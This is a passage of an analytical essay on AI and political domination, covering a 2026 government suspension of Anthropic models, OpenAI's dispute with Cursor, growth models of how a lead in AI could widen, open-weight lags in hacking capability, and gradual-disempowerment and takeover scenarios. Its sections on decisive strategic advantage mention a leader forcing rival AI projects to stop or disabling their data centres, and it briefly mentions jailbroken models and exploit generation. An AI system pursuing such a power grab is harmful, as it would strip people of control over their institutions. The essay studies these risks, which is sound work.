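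Most foreign users depended little on Fable, because it had been on sale for only three days. Changing models still took some work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, warns that a company may need to review its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any regulations for its sector before it switches. An institution that used Mythos to look for security holes in its own systems may have lost more, since Anthropic claimed that no other model was as good at this.

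But these users were worse placed than Anthropic on the other two conditions. A bank in Lisbon can do almost nothing to the US government. It took no part in the talks that ended the suspension, couldn't vote for or against the officials in charge, and had no published standard for regaining access. Its dependence was slight, but from its position the government's power over its access was close to arbitrary. On Lovett's account this is mild domination, which would become grave if the bank came to need such a model to operate.

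### A request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that, at the government's request, the company would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. Accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes that the company "was also asked" to limit the release, while Ghaffary and Eastland write that it acted under pressure from the administration. Winter-Levy and his co-authors first write that the government appeared to strong-arm OpenAI and later that the government barred the public release. None of these writers describes a letter like the one Anthropic received. The government later dropped the restriction.

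OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best product in an evening. If that was why it agreed, the government's power over OpenAI affected its decision without being used, as Pettit would expect. But OpenAI may equally have shared the government's security concerns or wanted good relations for commercial reasons, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI depends on the government about as much as Anthropic does, and has about as little to threaten it with. A government request is in one respect more arbitrary than an order, because a company that complies voluntarily has no decision to challenge in court, and officials never have to state their legal authority.

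The customers who had to wait are a harder case, because they did not lose access they already had to GPT-5.6. But OpenAI was willing to sell to them, and a third party stopped it. Stopping a willing seller from serving a willing buyer removes an option from both, so Pettit could count this as interference with the customers too.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Companies can also cut each other off. Cursor is a coding tool that gives programmers a choice of AI models from different developers. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November and would not give it any new models before then.

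OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. Both Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. The long feud between OpenAI and Musk may also have influenced the decision, but a supplier has a normal commercial reason to leave when its customer's owner has admitted breaking its rules.

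Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He also played down the damage. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, and programmers could still have reached them through their own OpenAI accounts or cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for its models in Cursor.

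The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. It includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and wider access to OpenAI's advanced Astra models through Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. Clubic reports a guess by TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data-centre capacity, but this is unconfirmed.

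Lovett's conditions were hardly met. Cursor depended on OpenAI for a small part of its business, had other suppliers eager to replace it, and belonged to a company large enough to bargain. The contract also limited OpenAI's power. OpenAI could cancel only within a set period after a change of ownership, and it gave 76 days' notice. But the contract let OpenAI judge whether it trusted the new owner, and in the three weeks after 12 November Cursor had access only as long as OpenAI chose to continue it. That would have alarmed a start-up that had built its whole product on OpenAI's models and had no rich parent company.

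### Other models and a short interruption

The most obvious reply to the June case is that nobody had to go without AI. Users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or many other models, so most were like the firm whose next best service is worth 90.

This reply works well for Anthropic's power over its customers but less well for the government's. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both come from American companies, and the government that stopped Fable could have stopped them too. We measure a company's power over a customer by comparing its product with the best one from any other company. To measure the government's power, we have to compare that product with the best model the government can't stop. Suppose this is an open-weight model on the firm's own server, worth 70 to the firm. The firm still loses at most 30 in the first month if a single American supplier cuts it off, but it loses 100 − (70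 − 20) = 50 if the government stops all of them. A better open-weight model would reduce that loss, but a sixth or seventh American supplier would not.

Another reply is that access came back within three weeks, before most customers had suffered much. Kolodny would probably object little, since he thinks brief inequalities matter less. Pettit would ask what restored access. If a court had overturned the order, or it had expired under a legal time limit, the law would have checked the government's power. Instead the government ended the suspension after negotiating with Anthropic, and Bove writes of an "overhanging risk" that it could turn the models off again whenever it saw fit.

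The harm to Americans did restrain the government, however. The shutdown deprived American companies and federal agencies of the models too, and it hurt one of the most valuable private companies in the country, so officials had reasons to settle quickly. Foreign users benefited from this only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from Americans. If it could have, Americans would have kept Fable and the pressure to lift the order would have been much weaker. The easing of 26 June already favoured US organisations. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. If developers learn to do this reliably, the next order could affect only foreigners and last much longer.

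### Security as a reason

Governments often restrict dangerous things, and it is reasonable to restrict a model that can break into computer systems. A pharmacist won't sell morphine to someone without a prescription, and few people would say he dominates his customers. The foreign users of Fable may even have gained from the suspension, since an attacker with a jailbroken model could have struck a hospital in Lisbon as easily as one in Chicago.

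But a good reason for using a power doesn't show that the power is under control. The pharmacist follows a published list of drugs, and his customer can find out why he refused and see a doctor about it. If he kept his own secret list and could change it overnight, she would be at his mercy even if every refusal so far had been wise. For Arnold and Harris, the test is whether anything forces the government to serve the interests of the people it restricts. American elections and courts give it some reason to consider Americans, but foreign users have to hope that their interests coincide with America's.

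Using nationality as the criterion makes this worse. An order against foreign nationals makes sense if officials feared foreign intelligence services, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass, and most of the foreigners covered were ordinary customers or allies. Export controls may simply have been the quickest legal tool available. That would excuse the officials who used them in a hurry, but it would also mean the law left foreigners easier to cut off than citizens who posed the same danger.

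Secrecy has some justification too. Publishing the details of a bypass could teach attackers how to use it, and a government can't hold a long public hearing while a dangerous model is online. These reasons support a short emergency power with prompt independent review much more than an indefinite order that ends when the officials who issued it are satisfied.

### Chips and chipmaking equipment

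American AI companies need things from abroad, so they can depend on other countries too. Emerson lists four ways the weaker party can restore the balance. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, find another source for it, make the stronger party value what it offers in return, or keep the stronger party from getting that elsewhere, usually by joining forces with others in the same position.

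Governments are already considering several of these. Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe some that want to build their own models and others that might pool their resources to build models and hardware together. They themselves recommend seeking leverage at a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that American companies can't easily replace. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every future they examine, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle-ranking countries.

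A few countries have such a chokepoint. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If the United States cut off Dutch users, the Dutch government could in principle stop ASML from supplying the factories that American developers rely on.

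Anthropic shut off Fable in an evening, but this leverage works more slowly. If ASML stopped delivering machines tomorrow, existing factories would go on making chips and existing data centres would go on running models. Stopping maintenance would do harm sooner, but probably still over months. The Netherlands also shares this leverage with the United States, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the United States has already successfully pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced ones out of China. ASML would also lose some of its largest customers under a Dutch embargo.

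Even so, a country that controls a chokepoint is far better protected than the bank in Lisbon. The Netherlands could still retaliate after losing access to a model, and American officials would know this before they ordered the cutoff. Emerson would insist that each government still had a great deal of power over the other. But neither could use that power freely, which weakens the charge that one dominates the other.

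Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold. Kenya, for example, makes no component that an American developer would struggle to buy elsewhere. Where a country does have this leverage, its government and a handful of companies hold it. A Dutch hospital that lost its AI system would have to hope that ministers in The Hague were willing to start a trade dispute with Washington on its behalf.

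## How large the lead becomes and how long it lasts

Losing access to an AI model does a user little harm if another model is nearly as good, as most of Fable's users found in June 2026. The harm would be much greater if the best models were far ahead of the rest, and whoever controlled them might also need less from other people. Each of the three positions therefore makes assumptions about how far ahead the leader gets, how long it stays ahead, and what its lead lets it do to everyone else.

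### What a decisive lead would be

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition and take over the world. On Pettit's account, the holder would dominate everyone else even without using this advantage, though a much smaller lead can be enough for domination.

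*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how people who expect such an advantage think it would arise. In their account, AI systems first take over most AI research. The leader, having the best systems, improves fastest, and the gap grows until nobody can close it. The leader then develops new weapons, such as defences that could stop a nuclear strike, or cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation. With these it can force every rival AI project to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Other experts expect AI to take over much human work but not to produce any military technology that lets one party prevail over all the others.

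A lead's size, its duration and its usefulness against other people can vary independently. Size is how much more the leader can do at a given moment, and duration is how long the others take to reach the same level. Chess programs have been far better than any human for about two decades, but this has given their owners no power over anyone. A much shorter lead can be enough in other cases, such as a burglary, where the burglar needs to be only ten minutes ahead of the police.

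### A fixed lag

How far ahead the leader is depends on how fast capability is growing as well as on the follower's lag in months. Suppose a follower always has the capability that the leader had four months ago. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(4/D), which is 2 when capability doubles every four months and 16 when it doubles every month.

Lyptus Research found something close to the slower case in offensive cybersecurity. It rated AI models by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks they could complete. According to The Decoder, that time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models have trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about twice as long as the best open models could. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle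 tasks about 50 times as long.

The same arithmetic applies to factories. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock and so does the work of about five people who each earn $50,000 a year. After running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, so an owner who spent all the earnings on more robots could double their number about every six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could eventually become much faster, with doublings in weeks or even days. They point out that fruit flies, which are complicated machines, can double their total mass in under a week.

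In Forethought's example, the United States, which now produces about a quarter of world output, produces 99% of it after such an explosion. In the table below, a hypothetical country with a quarter of world output starts this growth four months before all the others, which then grow at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Gain over the others from the head start | Share of world output afterwards |
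|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 35% |
| 4 months | 2 times | 40% |
| 1 month | 16 times | 84% |
| 2 weeks | about 400 times | 99% |

If the number of robots doubled every six months, a four-month head start would leave the leading country with about a third of world output. To reach 99%, it would have to keep growing at that rate for about four years while no other country grew. A prediction like Forethought's therefore holds only if growth is extraordinarily fast or the leader can keep other countries from starting.

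Countries might also grow at different rates, which would matter more over time than a head start. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that authoritarian governments could expand industry faster because they can force more saving or ignore environmental rules. If one country's industry doubled every six months and another's every eight months, the ratio of the first to the second would quadruple in four years and keep rising.

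### Growth that feeds on itself

In the fixed-lag model, capability doubles at a steady pace. If AI speeds up AI research, that pace should rise with capability. A simple way to represent this is to set the growth rate of output Y equal to its square, so that dY/dt = Y². The solution is Y(t) = 1/(1/Y0 − t), where Y0 is the starting level. The table shows output for a leader that starts at 1.1 and a follower that starts at 1.0.

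| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 9.17 | 5.00 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Here the leader is 11 times ahead by t = 0.9, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would have stayed 10% ahead forever. Most of that gain comes near the end. At t = 0.5 the two rivals are still close together, and an observer might conclude that the race is even.

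But the follower always reaches each level about 0.09 units of time (1/1.0 − 1/1.1) after the leader. If one unit is 44 months, the follower is four months behind at the start and still four months behind when the leader's level is 11 times its own. This weakens the claim that a small lead in automated research becomes impossible to close. Faster growth makes the leader's advantage enormous for a few months, but the follower still reaches the same level unless the leader uses those months to stop it, for instance by buying up the supply of chips or disabling the follower's data centres.

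Others might also be unable to respond in those months. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a four-month lead would contain forty months of normal progress, but judges, legislators and generals would still think at human speed. In their illustration, the Cuban Missile Crisis sped up tenfold lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

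AI will probably bring smaller gains in fields that have to wait for experiments, so a leader could be far ahead in hacking but only slightly ahead in medicine.

### What the models leave out

In the second model the leader's output becomes infinite at t = 0.91, which is impossible because shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would eventually limit real growth. If both sides' output is capped at 20, the leader reaches the cap at t = 0.86, when its output is about 2.8 times the follower's, and the follower catches up at t = 0.95. The largest gap depends almost entirely on the height of the cap, which nobody knows.

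Followers can also copy the leader. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. It works best when the leader sells its model to the public, so a leader that wants customers also makes its model easier to copy. A follower could also steal the model's weights and close the gap in a day, though it would still need the chips to run the model.

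Trade has a more ambiguous effect. If the leader sells access, a follower can use AI nearly as capable as the best without building anything. But the follower may then stop building its own models and come to depend on the leader, much as Bulgaria came to depend on Germany.

A leader can also hold back the others through secrecy or export restrictions. Neither model includes this, and it may affect the size and duration of the lead more than the growth rate does.

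### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models are the best evidence of what people could still use if every company refused to serve them. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the frontier by an average of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index.

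Such figures measure past lags, and the current lead may be longer. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 when it came out in April 2026. A closed model had first passed that level in November 2025, five months earlier. But three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 159. At the recent rate of progress, open-weight models would need more than six months to reach that score. The scores are uncertain, though, and the likely ranges for the two models overlap.

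The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, where governments have been quickest to restrict access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first analysis of this lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On one simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. A full attack on that network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

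AISI warns that this result doesn't predict future gaps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". A newer estimate, from 16 October 2026 in Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened again, but they give little reason to think it is about to close.

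A model half a year behind can still do a great deal. Later in October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Such a model could give a weaker party some means of retaliating against a stronger one, but it also gives criminals the same means of doing harm.

Comparisons of single models also leave out how much computing each side can afford. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about three hours with two million tokens, and more than ten hours with ten million. AISI found that open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Low prices help poorer users keep up on tasks that both models can do, but not on tasks that only the better model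 can do.

The lag also depends on whether developers continue to publish their models' weights. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba announced no plan to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing, China might stay a few months behind the United States while countries that depend on open weights fell years behind both.

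### Who holds the lead and who owns the chips

The lead among developers has become hard to keep. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These figures track models rather than developers, so they include changes in which a developer's new model overtook its own previous one.

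Every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Because the lead passed only from one American model to another, its frequent changes have not reduced the American government's power over foreign users.

Computing power is more concentrated than capability. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, which was falling and was smaller than the share of any one of the top American cloud companies. These estimates don't cover every chip, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

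Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the frontier despite having so few chips, probably in part because imitation takes fewer resources than invention. But imitation is less helpful for increasing the number of agents they can run at once. If a contest depends on that number, the American advantage may be closer to 14 to 1, which is larger than a seven-month lag suggests.

No single developer has most of this computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies, which gives the cloud companies some power over them. But the leading developers' share is growing, because their revenue and funding let them expand faster than everyone else.

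### Whether AI research already speeds itself up

The fixed-lag model and the self-feeding one look alike early on, but knowing whether AI is already accelerating AI research would help tell them apart. Anthropic's staff guessed that AI made those with access to the best internal model about 12 times as productive. The Lyptus figures also suggest some acceleration. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 9.8 months measured from 2019, and every 5.7 months measured from 2024.

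A twelvefold gain for researchers would speed up research by less than twelvefold, because experiments also take time. Suppose half of a project's time goes into thinking and programming and half into waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, which is less than twice as fast. AI could also shorten the second half by designing better experiments, but it would still need chips to run them.

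The public record suggests steady progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. The faster rate looks like a one-time increase caused by a new technique. So far the line has not curved upwards, as it would if feedback were strong.

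This index can follow a straight line even while models' abilities change very fast, since the length of the tasks they complete has grown exponentially over the same period. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so faster improvement inside a company would show up late. Developers have been spending far more on computing every year, which would have driven progress even without help from AI. There is good evidence that AI speeds up some research tasks, but only weak evidence that these gains have started to compound.

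### The American atomic monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Despite this lead, it couldn't make the Soviet Union do what it wanted. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. It tightened its hold on eastern Europe, where communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June it blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal.

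One reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Specialists needed days to assemble each one, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. The arsenal was enough to destroy cities but probably not enough to defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. American leaders were also reluctant to kill hundreds of thousands of civilians in a country that had just been their ally, and Soviet leaders could see this.

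The US monopoly on nuclear weapons was shorter than most American officials expected. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949.

The atomic bomb gave the United States some power. It helped force Japan's surrender, though Japan was already close to defeat, and it may have deterred Stalin from shooting down the aircraft that supplied Berlin. Historians still argue about how much it mattered after 1945, but four years without a nuclear rival did not give the United States general control.

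An equally large lead in AI might be easier to use. Advanced AI might be able to shut down one ministry's computers for an afternoon or run a factory, which an atomic bomb cannot do, and a threat to do limited damage is easier to believe than a threat to destroy Moscow. A developer can also copy a model as many times as its chips allow, so it would not face the shortage that the United States faced in 1946. But much of what checked American power came from the Soviet Union's size. A small country without a large army or powerful ally would have had far fewer ways to answer a threat, and the same would be true of one facing a state with far better AI.

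### Four possible worlds

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment advise middle powers, meaning countries that matter in world affairs but have no frontier models of their own. They base their advice on two questions. The first is how fast the frontier is moving. The second is how large the "frontier premium" is, which is the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Two possible answers to each question give four worlds, which they call Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

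In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, because huge amounts of computing power drive the gains and developers have learned to prevent distillation. Chinese systems fall further and further behind, partly because of American export controls. The United States can then restrict access, and it has a strong reason to do so because the best models have military uses. Allies may negotiate access for their government agencies, but the public gets much less. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the beginnings of this in the restrictions of June 2026.

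If progress were slow and the gap small, a country could wait for cheap models and focus on using them well, and its citizens would face mostly familiar inequality. If progress were fast and the gap small, the country would have to reorganise quickly, which would be harder on its workers and institutions, but no foreign government could deny it the technology. If progress were slow and the gap large, the country would have time to negotiate or build alternatives, but it would depend on someone else's permission in the meantime.

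The gap is therefore a better guide to domination than the speed, which mainly determines how long people have to respond. Winter-Levy and his co-authors add that the two are related, since progress that depends on enormous computing power is likely to be both fast and hard to copy. They also note that the world may move from one combination of speed and gap to another. At the end of 2026, the world doesn't fit neatly into any of the four combinations. Progress is fast, the gap in general capability is a few months, and the gap in cybersecurity is probably wider.

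### Observations that would favour each position

If open-weight models match Mythos Preview in cybersecurity in about half a year, as they did with earlier models, and developers still publish the weights, that would support the view that AI brings a familiar kind of inequality. Continued straight-line growth on Epoch AI's index would also support it, as would Chinese or European models sometimes taking the lead. If capability began to double much faster while the lag in months stayed the same, that would count against this view, because a four-month lag would then mean a much larger difference in capability.

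Three developments would be stronger evidence than growth in capability alone that AI frees its controllers from needing other people. The index could begin to curve upwards without a matching rise in spending on chips. One developer could hold the lead for a year or more through several generations of models, which none has clearly done since GPT-4. A developer could also make faster progress with far fewer staff, which would suggest that it no longer needed the people who could refuse to help it.

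Supporters of the dependence argument should track the gap between the best model a customer uses and the best one that no single government or company could take away. The argument requires neither acceleration nor a large lead among developers. The gap could widen even if American developers stayed level with one another, provided that publication slowed or businesses built their work around features that open-weight models lacked. If an open-weight model became good enough for everything a customer such as a hospital needs it to do, the gap could narrow even while frontier models improved quickly.

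## Whether people keep political leverage when their labour is not needed

Most people have leverage over the powerful because governments need them to work, pay taxes and sometimes fight, and companies need them as employees and customers. Few will ever get the chance to use it to stop a coup, as Berlin's civil servants did in 1920. If AI did the work, people might keep their votes, courts and property, but they would have much less to withhold. If those protections held anyway, someone who lost her job to AI could end up far poorer than the AI's owners without falling under their power.

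### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power through elections or revolt. A government that relies on income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and run honest courts. Software companies pay programmers well and offer perks such as free laundry because a rival would otherwise hire them.

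Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. A ruler who sells oil abroad can pay his army without having a productive population to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to bring governments and AI companies the same kind of income. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would gain no revenue by teaching children to read, and it might stop teaching them. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI doesn't run out and oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies.

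People have often been useful without gaining power. Planters in the American South relied on enslaved workers for almost everything, and those workers had no rights. In Qatar, foreigners do nearly all the work and have no vote, while the citizens, whose labour matters much less to the economy, receive generous benefits. Workers have leverage only if they can safely refuse to work and employers can't easily replace them. Many workers in democracies have some of this leverage, but they could lose it. They might then be in a position like that of Qatar's citizens, who live well but can't vote out the emir and depend on him for their comfort.

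### Losing influence without a power grab

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody set out to take it from them. They say people keep institutions working for them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because institutions can't run without people. Even a dictatorship needs human police, and a government that let its workers starve would soon run out of revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

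In their account, a state relies on its citizens for taxes, security and the working of the law. Most of its revenue comes from their labour. Its soldiers and police can refuse orders, and it can't treat their families too badly. Its officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply the rules. AI could take over much of this work.

Citizens could lose political leverage through a series of steps that each look sensible. A ministry might let AI decide benefit claims because it is faster than clerks and takes no bribes. A manufacturer might let AI choose its suppliers because a competitor has done so and cut its prices, and an army might automate its drones because a hostile neighbour has. Young people might then stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire and another reason to automate. None of these people wants citizens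 to lose influence, but anyone who held back could lose business, or a war, to someone who didn't. Eventually the state could function without its citizens' help. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

If officials could then do as they liked with the population, the state would dominate it in Pettit's sense, even if nobody had intended this. If the officials had lost control too, and competition between AI-run firms and armies determined what happened, the result would be closer to the domination by markets that Roberts finds in Marx. Pettit's school would hesitate to call that domination, because no agent would be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues add that paying everyone an income out of AI profits could make the political problem worse, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer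 depended on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a large assumption for a democracy, where people would probably notice that they were losing their jobs well before they lost their votes, and could use those votes to tax, slow or forbid automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion, and that a state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. The argument about rivals is convincing for armies and export industries, but less so for courts and welfare offices, where a country could keep human staff at some expense without risking defeat by its neighbours.

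### When revolt is a credible threat

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that ruling elites share power because people without a vote can still threaten strikes, riots and, in the extreme case, revolution. They use a simple model to work out when the threat of revolution is credible.

The model divides society into a rich elite and a larger number of poor citizens. The elite receives a share θ of all income, and the citizens receive 1 − θ. A revolution destroys a share μ of the economy's output, and the citizens divide the remaining 1 − μ. They gain from a revolution if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which means that the elite's share of income (θ) is greater than the share of output that the revolution would destroy (μ).

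Suppose the economy produces 100. The first row of the table describes an unequal society with ordinary industry. The other two describe possible societies in which AI does most of the work.

| Elite's share of income (θ) | Share of output a revolt destroys (μ) | Citizens' income now | Citizens' income after a revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 70 |

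In the first society, the citizens would gain 20 by revolting, so the elite has to give up about that much to prevent a revolt. The second society is more unequal. Its citizens are much poorer and have far more reason to be angry, but they would lose half of what they have left by revolting, so the elite can safely offer them nothing.

The third society is just as unequal, but a revolt there would be extremely attractive. The effect of AI therefore depends on how much of an automated economy would survive a change of owners. After past revolutions, engineers and managers often fled abroad and took their skills with them. Automated factories would stay in place and might keep working for whoever captured them. But their owners might be able to lock the software or wipe the models remotely. Anthropic shut off Fable around the world in an evening. If owners can do that, the second society is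 more realistic than the third.

Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why elites gave people the vote when they could have promised them money. The citizens' opportunity to revolt usually passes quickly, because it comes from something like a lost war or a failed harvest. Once it has passed, the elite can break its promises. Citizens who expect this may revolt anyway, unless the elite gives them a lasting share of power through democracy, which is harder to take back than a subsidy.

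On this theory, a country that is still a dictatorship when AI replaces its workers may have missed its chance to democratise, because the moments of weakness that forced earlier elites to concede might not come again. Existing democracies have better prospects under the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest at the end of their book that if unions and left-wing parties continued to weaken, democracy would become more secure but would redistribute less, since the rich have little reason to overthrow a system that costs them little. People would then keep the vote despite the inequality. But Acemoglu and Robinson were writing about a world in which workers' skills were becoming more valuable, and under the intelligence curse those skills would become less valuable.

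Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, criticises the pair for inferring what a group will do from what would benefit it. If a revolution succeeds, everyone gains, including those who stayed at home, so each person would rather let others take the risk. North Koreans have a very strong common interest in a change of government, yet they have not revolted.

The book discusses the difficulty of organising. It describes how the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought French rule in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who cooperated and could withhold it from those who did not. But Acemoglu and Robinson then loosely include this difficulty in μ, along with physical destruction, and return to the simple condition. Apolte's objection seems right to the extent that two equally unequal countries can differ completely in whether their people can act together. A government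 that wants to prevent revolt can concentrate on keeping people from organising, instead of making the country fairer or threatening to wreck its economy.

### Oil, democracy and Norway

Oil states give some idea of how governments behave when much of their income doesn't come from their citizens' work. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil could tax lightly and spend freely, which weakened demands for representation. They could also spend more on internal security. And oil brought in wealth without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that have helped workers elsewhere to organise.

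Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries can mislead, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differed in many ways before anyone found oil. They instead followed each country over time, using records from as far back as 1800. They found no long-run tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some signs of the opposite. Chile fits their view. Around 1900, its government got about half its revenue from nitrate and iodine, and the country had a competitive parliament, though only literate men could vote.

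Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after many governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from poor countries' oil. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from a ruler who controls the income, and AI would be most dangerous where the government owned the AI companies or relied on taxes from them. But their finding is evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive, and there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

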